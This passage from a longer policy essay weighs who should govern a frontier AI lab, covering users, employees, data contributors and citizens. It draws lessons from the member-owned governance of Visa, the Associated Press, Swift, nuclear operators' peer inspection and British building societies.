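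Users could misuse their votes without meaning any harm. They might choose lower prices over safety testing, or vote for fewer refusals, because each user would benefit while outsiders bore most of the risk. Members of other cooperatives have harmed outsiders when they benefited from doing so.

Employees live under the rules of the firm. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in the 1980s that this gives workers much the same claim to govern a firm as citizens have to govern a state. Employees of a frontier lab also know things that no other group does, such as whether managers skipped a test. That is a good reason to listen to them, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that expertise justifies extra votes. In their view, experts should influence decisions by persuading other voters, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests.

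A few thousand employees would be a very small electorate for a technology that affects hundreds of millions of people. They could vote for higher pay for themselves or, if they own stock, for releasing a model early to raise the share price. Their strongest claim is probably to a minority of board seats and to protection when they report dangers.

### People whose work trained the model

Anthropic considered giving contributors a stake soon after it began. In the summer of 2021, its leaders circulated a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers." The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit in which authors accused the company of pirating their books. In its January 2026 *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had denied many of the requests to seal material in the case.

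RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, attributed the memo to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026). The group later wrote in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) that nobody knows who wrote it. Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the memo's margins.

The memo's author thought that a few companies were training AI on the work of very many people, keeping the profits and gradually making that work obsolete. If nothing changed, AI companies would become unpopular, creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down. The memo proposed treating each trained model as a kind of company, in which contributors would hold equity in proportion to what they had supplied and receive a share of the profits. Companies would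 at first grant the equity voluntarily, which would later become a norm and then a legal right. Jones compared the arrangement to farming and forestry, where many suppliers can organize so that no single buyer takes all the value.

Anthropic did not build this, and according to RadicalxChange no other AI company has publicly proposed it. The group says this is because a company that paid for data would be at a disadvantage against competitors that took it for free. It wants Congress to exempt groups of rights holders from antitrust law so that they can bargain jointly with AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks fail. The proposal is modeled on the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let American farm cooperatives bargain together. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also recommends letting rights holders negotiate as a group.

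To divide the money, the group relies on a method by the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez. The method uses scaling laws, which relate the amount of training data to a model's performance, to estimate the data's total value. It then uses the training mixture, the proportions of books, code, news and so on, to divide that sum among kinds of contributor. This might work for paying large groups, but it would not give the value of one person's blog, so it offers little help in deciding how many votes the blogger should have.

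In a September 2026 court filing, described in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic argued that a general-purpose model needs essentially all publicly available text. By that argument, nearly anyone who has written on the open web is a contributor.

The settlement in *Bartz* shows how much work it takes to identify even the owners who are easiest to find. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the fund provides about $3,000 per work before costs, which implies roughly 500,000 works. A federal judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. To find the owners, the administrator combined lists from authors'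 associations and more than 170 publishers with ISBN data, copyright records, commercial data from companies such as Amazon, and web searches, according to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026). Nobody could do the same for deleted forum posts written under false names.

Contributors who got votes might use them to protect their trades. Illustrators, for instance, could stop a model from drawing even if most other people wanted it to.

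### Income and votes

Contributors can have a claim to money without having a claim to votes. A single payment can compensate them for what a company has already taken, as in *Bartz*, while a vote concerns what the company does next. A novelist whose book helped to train Claude has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether it should answer questions about explosives, but she has a particular interest in whether it imitates her style and how Anthropic gets more books. That seems a good argument for giving contributors votes on the rules for data, but not for giving them control of the lab.

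Companies can easily separate the two, as Anthropic does with its Class N stock and its trustees. When the labs talk about sharing AI with the public, they mostly mean income. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* describes a paper in which Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possible ways to support people if unemployment becomes extreme.

The memo's supporters want equity because a government can cancel a benefit more easily than it can take away property. But owners without votes have no say in whether the company pays a dividend. They need at least a veto over changes to their own rights, and ordinary company law often gives them one. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion raised the opposite worry, that people who receive money from AI may stop objecting to how companies use the technology.

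### Citizens, shareholders and the state

Senator Bernie Sanders wants citizens to have both income and votes. He introduced a bill on June 18, 2026, arguing that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and the work of tens of millions of people. Its main provision is a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

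The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have one representative each for labor, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and one member with experience running large funds. No party could hold more than four seats. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

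When Senator Sanders first announced the plan, Fortune described it as giving ordinary Americans voting rights. His own article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed giving the government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The bill as he introduced it gives citizens less direct control than a cooperative, where members vote for the directors themselves. Citizens would vote for a president and senators, who would choose commissioners, who would vote for the directors who supervise the executives.

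Half the stock might not carry half the votes either. The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition*, notes that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 for the fund to own half. But at Anthropic, new shares would not weaken the founders' controlling share or the trust's right to elect most of the directors. The bill would take equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding, but it is unclear how that would work for a single controlling share. Congress might have to override Anthropic's charter before the commission could block anything.

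According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If everyone's knowledge went into these models, a fund for Americans alone would leave out most of the people who contributed. The commissioners might also hesitate to slow the companies down, since a 10% fall in the fund's value would cut the dividend by $35 billion. A president with a friendly Senate could fill most of the commission's seats with allies who wanted the models to favor their politics.

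In Bostrom's model of widely held shares, people's votes depend on how much they invest. Foreigners can invest too, but a person with no savings depends on a government or charity to vote on her behalf. Bostrom thinks it is an advantage that a company and its host government could each stop the other, whereas a government project would need only the government's approval. Critics object that the model would leave founders and early investors with an enormous windfall. Bostrom replies that governments could still tax it.

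Governments could instead give every citizen shares to hold personally. RadicalxChange argues against this, citing Russia in the 1990s, where well-placed buyers quickly and cheaply acquired the shares the state had distributed. A cooperative avoids this problem because members cannot normally sell their votes.

The group prefers to put each powerful model in a public trust and license companies to run it. A company would set a price for its license, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to sell the license to any approved rival that offered the price. Taiwan used a similar rule for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. The group concedes that the company willing to pay most for a model may be the one that would exploit it most aggressively.

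The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies be split up if they fail financially. Research would move to national laboratories supervised by Congress, and researchers would receive civil-service pay. Local or regional public bodies would own the data centers and run them like water or electricity utilities. The condition of financial failure had clearly not been met in November 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

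Nationalization would make the government clearly responsible to citizens for what a model does. But it would also give the people in power direct control over a tool that hundreds of millions of people use to get information. Several commenters on the essay said they did not trust the present government, or any government, with that control. Voters can remove a government at most once every few years, and they would have to weigh its handling of AI against taxes, wars and every other issue.

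### Everyone affected, and organizations

A worldwide electorate would fit Goodin's argument best, but nobody has a list of its members. His later work, *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010), offers a more practical way to begin. It points out that universal voting came late in the history of democracies, after limits on arbitrary rule and some way to hold rulers to account. The equivalents of these earlier steps for a lab might be published rules, outside inspection and a right to compensation for harm, none of which requires a worldwide vote.

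Such an electorate could also be oppressive. A majority might want models to refuse to discuss contraception or to criticize religion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's answer is that a matter in which only one person has a stake is for that person alone to decide. By that principle, a private conversation that harms nobody else should not be put to a vote. But people will disagree about which conversations harm nobody else, so somebody would have to judge.

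Organizations are a more practical route to broad representation, because a few hundred of them could govern a lab more easily than millions of individuals could. Trade unions, consumer groups, authors' associations and patients' charities already have members, staff and some experience of bargaining. Authors' associations also supplied many of the names in the *Bartz* case, so they can help with enrollment.

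Membership through organizations puts another layer between the person and the decision. A union leader may care more about the union's position than about what its members want from an AI model. Professional bodies may be tempted to protect their members' work. A doctors' association, for example, could vote to have models refuse to give medical advice and call it a safety measure. People who belong to no organization, who are often poor or isolated, would have no voice. An AI cooperative could reduce the gap between leaders and members by making each organization poll its members before important votes, but it can do little for people who belong to none.

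### Dividing the seats and breaking deadlocks

Since each group has a partial claim, a multi-stakeholder cooperative looks attractive, but much depends on how votes are divided and how many are needed to decide. Suppose that users, employees and business customers each elect two directors, contributors elect one, and decisions need four of the seven votes. If each group's directors vote together, the contributors' director never affects the outcome, because any two of the larger groups already have four votes, while one of them plus the contributors has only three. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the same numbers to show that a person can have a vote but no power.

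If decisions needed five votes instead, any three of the four classes could pass a decision together. The contributors' single seat would then give them as much voting power as any other class has with two seats. The voting threshold can therefore matter as much as the number of seats.

Somebody has to choose these numbers before there are any members to vote on them. This is the boundary problem again. In practice the founders would choose, and any class they had treated generously would resist later changes. One remedy is for the first division to expire after a few years unless a majority of every class renews it. If the classes cannot agree, a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, could set a new division.

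The *Bartz* lawyers faced a small version of this problem, because authors and publishers both had claims to the same books. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) proposed an equal split as the default. Textbook contracts vary too much for that, and *Declaration of Kim Pawlak in Support of Motion to Intervene* (Pawlak, 2025) describes a different procedure for educational works. Each side states the percentage it thinks it should get, the two exchange information, and a court-appointed special master decides if they still disagree. If only one side files a claim, it gets the percentage it asked for. A lab with several classes of member would probably face the same problem, since the classes with lawyers and staff would do better than those without.

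A board can compromise over money by splitting it, but a decision to release a model is yes or no. A tied vote leaves things as they are, which is usually the cautious result when the board is deciding whether to release a new model, but keeps a dangerous model in use when the board is deciding whether to withdraw it. The rules could let any one class of members suspend a model for a month while an outside arbitrator looks at the evidence. Employees might then threaten a suspension during pay talks, so the arbitrator would need the power to end it early. An independent chair with a casting vote is faster, but the classes will fight over who appoints the chair.

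### People who cannot enroll

Children use AI models and will live with the results longer than adults will, but few people would let a six-year-old vote on a model specification. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age as a test of competence because it is public, carries no stigma and excludes everyone for a time. They think children's interests should still count in full, with trustees using the share of power that children cannot use themselves. They consider parents the best trustees for many decisions, although the state and its teachers limit parents' power over education. But they see no reason to think that parents judge long-term political questions better than other adults, so they would spread the children's share of power over the whole electorate.

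They suggest the same for future generations. In a country, this means trusting adult voters to think about the future, which is reasonable enough when nearly all adults can vote. It is less reassuring in a cooperative of AI users, who may be younger, richer and more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the population. Separate trustees with their own seats would be safer there. A cooperative could also reduce the influence of people who will not live with the consequences. Axel Gosseries considers whether old people's votes should count for less in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Boundary Problem* (2022).

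In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that the all-affected principle requires us to represent distant generations, because he thinks we cannot affect them. The usual argument for this view is that different choices today lead to different people being born, so no particular future person is better or worse off because of what we choose. Even if he is right about the principle, most people would still think it wrong to leave behind a ruined world, and would want someone on the board to object.

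Adults who don't use AI could enroll if membership did not require an account. Many would not bother, and some who object to AI altogether would be unlikely to join an AI company even to protect themselves from it. A cooperative could fill a few board seats by lot from the general population, so that these people's views reached the board without their joining. Those directors and the trustees for children would be especially important for decisions that no later vote could undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Giving them a veto over only those decisions would help protect people who cannot vote, and it would not let a few unelected directors run the company.

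## Cooperatives that run shared infrastructure: Visa, the Associated Press, SWIFT and nuclear operators

Several member-governed institutions have run systems that millions of non-members depended on. Banks owned the Visa card network from 1970 until 2007, and newspapers still own the Associated Press. Swift, another cooperative of banks, carries payment instructions between countries. American nuclear operators jointly run an institute that inspects their plants. In all four cases the members were organizations, mostly companies with expert staff and lawyers, so these histories are a better guide to a lab governed by its business customers than to one with millions of individual members. They are also evidence of how members treat outsiders who would have had a say under the all-affected principle.

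### Visa

In the 1960s, Bank of America licensed its BankAmericard to other banks, which were then selling a competitor's product. Dee Hock, who worked for one of those banks in Seattle, thought the card could not succeed if a single bank owned it. As the Collective Intelligence Project recounts, he persuaded Bank of America to transfer it to a separate company that the participating banks would own.

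By 2003 about 14,000 banks owned Visa U.S.A., according to the federal appeals court that ruled on the government's antitrust case against it (Second Circuit, 2003). Visa U.S.A. was a nonprofit funded by members' fees, and it kept its surplus mainly to pay merchants if a member bank defaulted. It ran the network and wrote the rules, while the banks issued the cards, competed for cardholders and made the profits. Visa International, which owned the brand, had a 26-member board, with two to eight seats for each of six world regions. Regions governed their own affairs unless a matter affected the worldwide program, and the international board decided which matters did.

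The members' most contentious joint decision was the size of the interchange fee, which the merchant's bank paid to the bank that had issued the card. When a customer spent $100 by card, the merchant typically received $98, the issuing bank received $1.40 as the interchange fee, and the merchant's own bank kept the other 60 cents. Through Visa, the banks jointly set a fee that merchants ultimately paid but had no vote on. Merchants testified that they could not refuse the cards even if the fees rose sharply, because their customers wanted to use them. Both Visa and its rival MasterCard had recently raised their fees, and no merchant had stopped taking either card.

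Walmart and other merchants instead sued in 1996 over a rule that forced shops accepting Visa or MasterCard credit cards to accept the networks' debit cards too. The networks settled for about $3 billion in 2003. Starting in 2005, other merchants sued over the interchange fees themselves, and eventually won a settlement of more than $5 billion.

The government's case was about rules that shut out competing card companies. Under a 1991 bylaw, a bank lost its Visa membership if it issued an American Express or Discover card, or any other card that Visa's board considered competitive. The banks made an exception for MasterCard, which many of them also owned, and MasterCard adopted a similar rule in 1996. The two networks handled about 73% of American credit and charge card spending in 1999, and no US bank would give up both to issue American Express cards. The trial court found that three large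 banks would have issued them if the rules had allowed it.

Visa and MasterCard argued that their rules against issuing American Express or Discover cards held their members together. The Second Circuit disagreed, because banks had long issued both Visa and MasterCard cards without harming either network. In countries where Visa had no such rule, some members also issued American Express cards, and Visa responded by improving what it offered them. The networks also compared themselves to Coca-Cola signing an exclusive contract with its truckers. The court answered that Coca-Cola is one company, while Visa and MasterCard were "consortiums of competitors" whose members had agreed not to compete in ways that hurt the group. It upheld an order to scrap the rules. American Express and Discover then sued for damages, and the networks settled for more than $6 billion.

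An AI cooperative of competing firms would face the same legal risk. Suppose 250 companies owned a lab and voted to expel any member that built products on another lab's model. A court could well treat this as an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival, especially if the lab had a large share of the market.

The banks soon gave up their ownership. In October 2007 Visa's US, Canadian and international associations merged into a company, Visa Inc., which listed its shares in March 2008. It raised $17.9 billion, then the largest initial public offering in American history. The banks did very well out of the change, as Visa used more than half of that money to buy back shares from them. Visa set aside another $3 billion for lawsuits. Legal exposure was probably an important reason for the change, since a company with independent directors is harder to portray as a conspiracy of banks.

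Merchants kept complaining after investors took over Visa from the banks, and in 2024 the Justice Department accused the company of illegally monopolizing debit cards. A dominant network can evidently charge outsiders high fees whoever owns it. Bank ownership made this easier in one respect, because it gave thousands of competing banks a place to agree on the price.

### The Associated Press

New York newspapers founded the Associated Press (AP) in 1846 to share the cost of gathering news. Nearly a century later, the trial court in another antitrust case found that hardly any newspaper could afford to collect the world's news alone. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), AP had 1,247 members in 1942 and charged them only what the service cost to run. Each member had to give AP the spontaneous news of its own district, such as a fire or a crash,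 and could not give it to anyone else.

AP was a cooperative, but a small group of its members ran it. Every member had one vote for directors, plus an extra vote for each $25 of AP bonds they held, so a newspaper with a $1,000 bond had 41 votes. Ninety-nine members, or 8% of the total, owned more than half of the bonds in blocks of at least $1,000, and the trial court found that bondholders' votes decided who sat on the board. The bylaws kept some members from buying as many bonds as others. The directors divided AP's costs among the members and could fine or suspend them, and members had no right to appeal these decisions.

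A newspaper could join the Associated Press (AP) easily and without paying if it did not compete with any existing member. If it did, the member it competed with could originally veto its application. After the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against AP in 1900, its members reorganized in New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest," which only a four-fifths vote of all members could override.

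AP's members changed the admission rules again in 1942, when the Justice Department was already investigating. An applicant whose competitor objected now needed a majority vote and had to pay 10% of all that AP had charged members in the same city and field since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, this came to $1,432,142.73. The applicant also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services. Marshall Field's *Chicago Sun*, founded in 1941 to compete with the *Chicago Tribune*, was among the papers that failed to get in.

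The Supreme Court ruled against AP in June 1945. AP's members accounted for about 83% of the circulation of English-language daily papers in the United States, and had all agreed to keep their news from non-members. AP argued that newspapers could manage without it and that the government was interfering with press freedom. Justice Hugo Black replied that freedom to publish is guaranteed by the Constitution, "but freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a clash between an idea of press freedom that put the leading newspapers first and one that put their readers and smaller competitors first.

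The remedy was fairly modest. AP could still choose its members, but a member newspaper could no longer set conditions on the admission of a local competitor. AP also had to disregard how a new member might affect existing members' business. AP survived the change without trouble and remains a cooperative today, which suggests that it had not needed the power to exclude rivals to work.

The Associated Press's investor-owned rivals also treated newcomers badly. United Press and the International News Service contractually required a new newspaper to compensate the existing customer in its city before it could buy the service. In 26 cities, the established papers had contracts with all three agencies. The cooperative form let more than a thousand newspapers act together to exclude competitors, but the rivals' contracts show that it didn't create the wish to do so.

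The Collective Intelligence Project credits the cooperative structure with making AP a source that papers of different political views could trust. That is plausible, since Republican and Democratic publishers both had to be able to print its reports. But United Press, which was not a cooperative, also sold news to papers of all parties, so it had the same reason to be neutral.

A frontier model could become as hard to do without as a wire service. If law firms owned one, they would be tempted to keep it from new law firms. Open membership is the first cooperative principle, but AP's members called themselves a cooperative and still kept competitors out. A lab's charter would need to forbid members from excluding competitors and let rejected applicants appeal to an outsider.

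### Swift

Swift dates from 1973, when banks wanted to replace the telex machine. It carries the messages in which banks tell each other to move money, but doesn't hold or move the money itself. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories use it. Its general counsel, Nathan Van De Velde, told a Belgian parliamentary committee that the network handles transfers worth the world's annual output about every three days (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*).

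About 2,400 financial institutions own Swift, and each share carries one vote. Swift set the price of a share at €9,365 in June 2025. At least every three years, it reallocates the shares according to how much each institution has paid for its messaging services, so institutions that use Swift more get more votes. The farm marketing cooperatives Hansmann describes also tie votes to use, on a smaller scale.

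Nations that use Swift more also get more board seats, up to a limit. According to Swift, the six nations with the most shares may each propose two of the 25 directors, the next ten may each propose one, and the rest share at most three. The top six can therefore propose 12 directors, one short of a majority. A cooperative AI lab could copy this almost directly. Votes in proportion to spending would reflect how much each customer relies on the model, and a cap would stop the largest customers from controlling the lab by themselves.

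Swift can amend its bylaws only if holders of at least 75% of all shares take part in the vote, in person or through a representative, and at least 75% of the votes cast are in favor. This is practical because the voters are banks with legal departments, and they can vote online or appoint a representative. An AI cooperative of individuals with the same turnout requirement might never be able to amend its rules.

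Most of the institutions on Swift's network own no shares, although some are subsidiaries of shareholders. Institutions without shares can join national user groups, which discuss operations with Swift but don't elect directors. The people whose payments pass through the network have even less influence. In 2006 newspapers revealed that Swift had been giving the US Treasury records of international payments under secret subpoenas since the attacks of September 11, 2001. If the members of a cooperative AI lab were companies, the people using its AI would be in a similar position, because the lab would hold their conversations and they would have no vote on who could read them.

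The main outside check on Swift comes from the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies. They supervise it jointly, led by the National Bank of Belgium because Swift has its headquarters near Brussels. For more than two decades they had no binding rules for it. Versluys (2025), in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, says they relied on "moral suasion," which meant they set out their expectations and tried to persuade Swift to meet them.

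Belgium's parliament passed a law in April 2025 to make this oversight enforceable, and it was due to take effect in early 2026. The law applies to financial messaging companies above a certain size, and only Swift is large enough. It requires separate supervisory and management boards, independent directors and tests of directors' fitness. It also gives the National Bank of Belgium stronger powers to obtain information.

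When a committee member asked what problem at Swift the law was supposed to solve, Van De Velde said it was not a response to recent events. Another member recalled that Swift had refused a request for information about Russian transactions during the war in Ukraine. Swift itself had planned to replace its 25 directors with a smaller supervisory board that included independents, and to give shareholders a separate council to influence its business strategy. Swift's members still had to approve the changes at the general meeting, but the law had narrowed their options.

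The sanctions cases show more plainly where the members' control ends. In March 2012 Swift cut off about 30 Iranian banks under a European Union regulation. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) quotes Swift's chief executive, Lazaro Campos, calling this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step." Swift reconnected many of them in 2016 after the EU lifted its sanctions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect certain Russian and Belarusian banks, and it added more Russian ones in 2025. In its statement on sanctions, Swift says it is neutral and has no authority to decide whom to sanction. As a Belgian company, it has to follow EU law, so Russian banks' long-standing membership in the cooperative did not protect them.

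In November 2018 Swift suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without citing any EU order. It called the step regrettable and said it had acted in the interest of the stability and integrity of the global financial system. The United States had just reimposed its own sanctions on Iran, while the EU was trying to keep trade with Iran open. American officials had warned that Swift could face penalties, and its largest shareholders are banks that need access to dollars. These pressures probably mattered more than any principle of neutrality.

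A member-governed lab would face the same limits. Its home government could order it to cut off foreign users or delay a model, and the members could not overrule it. Another powerful government might force the lab to comply by threatening its chip or data center suppliers. A lab with members around the world would have to warn them that some could lose access to the model by law, whatever its charter promised.

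### Nuclear operators as inspectors of each other

A partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged public trust in every American reactor. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Most of its board members are chief executives of member companies.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators visits each plant. They watch the control room, check maintenance and interview workers, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the industry's chief executives hear the ratings at a yearly meeting, where an executive with a poor rating sits among peers who could lose a lot of money through his mistakes.

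The ratings also affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Without these rules, members would be paying for accidents at plants they knew little about. The link to premiums also gives operators a financial reason to follow the inspectors' advice.

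*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of these changes, considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' situation after Three Mile Island, when an accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but the government was also tightening its own rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

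The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that INPO needed government backing. INPO's inspectors had criticized the plant for years, and its managers had largely ignored them. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing report on the company's management. With the plant closed and losing money, the peer pressure worked, and the company's top executives left soon afterward.

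INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) was part of the industry's response.

Confidentiality probably helps INPO, because plant workers speak more openly when their words won't be made public. The NRC can see the inspection reports, but people who live near a plant can't, so they have to trust the NRC to read them carefully.

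### Why members police each other

Suppose that fifty companies run reactors, and that an accident at any of them would cost each company $1 billion in shutdowns and new regulation. If a joint inspection program lowered the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points a year, each company would gain $2 million a year on average, or $100 million for all fifty. The program would be worth paying for if it cost $60 million a year. But each company would still like to skip the inspections at its own plant and benefit from everyone else's, so membership has to be compulsory in practice, and the insurance mutual makes it compulsory.

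Suppose that an accident would also cost the public $100 billion. The same reduction in risk would be worth another $200 million a year to people outside the industry. If the program cost $150 million, the companies would refuse to pay for it, although the total benefit would be $300 million. Members who share a risk will inspect each other, but only as far as it saves them money, so a regulator has to require the further inspection that would benefit the public.

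American law makes the operators share part of the public's losses as well. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator buys ordinary liability insurance for its own reactors. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* calls these contributions deferred premiums and makes operators guarantee them in advance. With about 95 reactors, the pool totals about $15 billion. The law also caps the industry's liability, so the public could still bear most of the cost of an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

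### Whether AI developers share the incentive

Frontier labs are partly in the same position. If one lab's model helped cause a disaster, voters would probably demand restrictions on all of the labs, without distinguishing between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The labs also depend on the same investors and on permission to build data centers, and they could lose both after a disaster. Each lab therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, which suggests that they recognize this.

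However, AI labs compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had their territory to themselves, so they could show their problems to another utility's engineers without losing customers. Inspectors from one AI lab would see its competitors' most valuable secrets. A lab can also gain from another lab's smaller failures, because business customers can switch within days if a model leaks their data. Labs therefore have the strongest incentive to police each other over accidents large enough to discredit the whole industry. Such accidents have been rare so far and are the hardest to learn about from experience.

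INPO carried on after many American states opened their electricity markets to competition from the 1990s onward, so this objection is not decisive. But INPO already existed by then, and starting such a body among rivals may be harder. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US commission that investigated it urged oil companies to set up their own version of INPO, while noting that they were more competitive and more protective of their technology than nuclear operators. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but under the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association and lobby, and without an equivalent of the nuclear insurance mutual.

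Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like. An inspector of a frontier lab can check who has access to the weights or whether staff ran the tests they promised, much as INPO checks maintenance records, but it is far less clear what tests would show that a new model is safe. Foreign labs and developers who publish their weights would also stay outside any club unless a government made them join, and their accidents could still harm its members.

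A government could strengthen the incentive by making frontier developers share liability, as Price-Anderson does. Suppose five labs each had to pay a fifth of the damage caused by any of their models. After a $50 billion accident, each would owe $10 billion, so they would all want to know what the others were doing. But a careless lab would also pay only $10 billion for an accident that was entirely its own fault. The pool would therefore have to charge riskier labs more, which would require inspections and ratings that its members trusted.

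A mutual insurer could do this work, as the nuclear one does, but it would start without a long record of losses from which to set premiums. Five members are also too few to spread a large loss well, and two labs with similar training methods might suffer the same failure at once. An AI mutual would probably need a limit on its payouts and government cover above that, so the public would again carry the largest risks. Its inspections might still be worth having for their own sake.

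The antitrust rulings also complicate plans for a safety mutual. If it fined a lab for releasing a model too early, or expelled the lab and so left it uninsured, it would be enforcing an agreement among competitors about how to compete. The labs could argue that safety justified the agreement, and might win. But in the AP case the Supreme Court pointed out that when Congress wanted to let cooperatives interfere with competition, it had said so in legislation. Developers would be wise to ask for a similar law first, and Congress could demand outside supervision in return.

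### What a frontier lab could copy

All four bodies did a fairly narrow job for their members. Visa's banks shared a network and a rulebook but set their own interest rates and picked their own customers. Newspapers received the same AP report but wrote their own editorials. Swift's members had to agree on message formats, a technical question with an answer most of them could accept. Each body also cost little compared with its members' own businesses, so they could pay for it out of fees.

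The members of a cooperative that trained a frontier model would have to agree on what the model should refuse to do and spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. The nearest equivalent to Visa or Swift in AI would be a body that ran something smaller that many developers and customers need, such as a common set of safety tests or a standard way for AI agents to prove whom they act for. Such a body would be much easier to set up than a cooperative frontier lab, but it would leave most decisions about the models with their developers.

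If a cooperative owned a lab, its choice of members would matter a great deal. Large business customers could send experts to its committees, as banks do at Swift, but individuals would have to act through organizations with their own staff. User associations in each country could propose directors, as national groups of banks do for Swift's board. These associations would need money, and if it came from the lab, they might not be very independent of the lab.

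People without votes would need protection from the start. Members of Visa and AP used their rules against outsiders when they stood to gain, and stopped when the government took them to court. AP's members kept special powers to obstruct their competitors from 1900 until 1945, and Visa's 1991 bylaw was still in dispute twelve years later. A frontier model can be out of date within a year, so a court would probably rule long after the harm was done. Outsiders would be safer if the charter gave them a right of access to the model on fair terms, and if an inspector whom the members could not dismiss had the power to publish its findings.

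## How large cooperatives have failed or converted

The banks that owned Visa gave up its cooperative structure while it was thriving. Millions of members of British building societies had already given up theirs, because conversion gave them an immediate payout from reserves that earlier members had built up. Other large cooperatives got into serious trouble when they ran short of money, and inquiries have examined how far member control was to blame.

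### British building societies

A building society is a mutual that takes its members' savings and lends them to other members to buy homes. By the 1980s the larger societies had built up big reserves over a century or more. The Building Societies Act of 1986 let a society become a shareholder-owned bank if its members voted for it. Abbey National converted in 1989 and gave each member 100 free shares. By the end of 2000, nine more societies had floated on the stock market or sold themselves to banks. Halifax, the largest, floated in 1997 after 97% of those who voted approved. Its members received shares worth more than £2,000 on average.

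They had a clear financial reason to agree. Suppose a society has a million members and reserves of £1 billion, so each member would receive £1,000 if it converted. If it stays mutual, it can pay savers a quarter of a percentage point more than a bank, because it has no shareholders to pay. A member with £4,000 in her account would gain £10 a year from this and need a century to collect £1,000, while a member with £40,000 would need ten years. Future members have the most to lose from conversion, but they cannot vote on it.

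The windfalls attracted people who had no other interest in the societies and opened accounts with £100 or so wherever a conversion seemed likely. Newspapers called them carpetbaggers. The 1986 Act did little to stop them. In 1994 the High Court held that Lloyds Bank, which was buying the Cheltenham & Gloucester, could not pay cash to people who had been members for less than two years. But a society that floated could still give free shares to newer members. In 1999 Stephen Major, a plumber from Northern Ireland, proposed that Bradford & Bingley convert. Its board opposed the proposal, but 62% of those voting backed it.

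Nationwide, whose members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998, found a better defense against it. Since late 1997 it has made new members sign over any windfall from conversion to charity, so they can still vote to convert but have no financial reason to. Most other societies adopted similar rules, often covering the first five years of membership.

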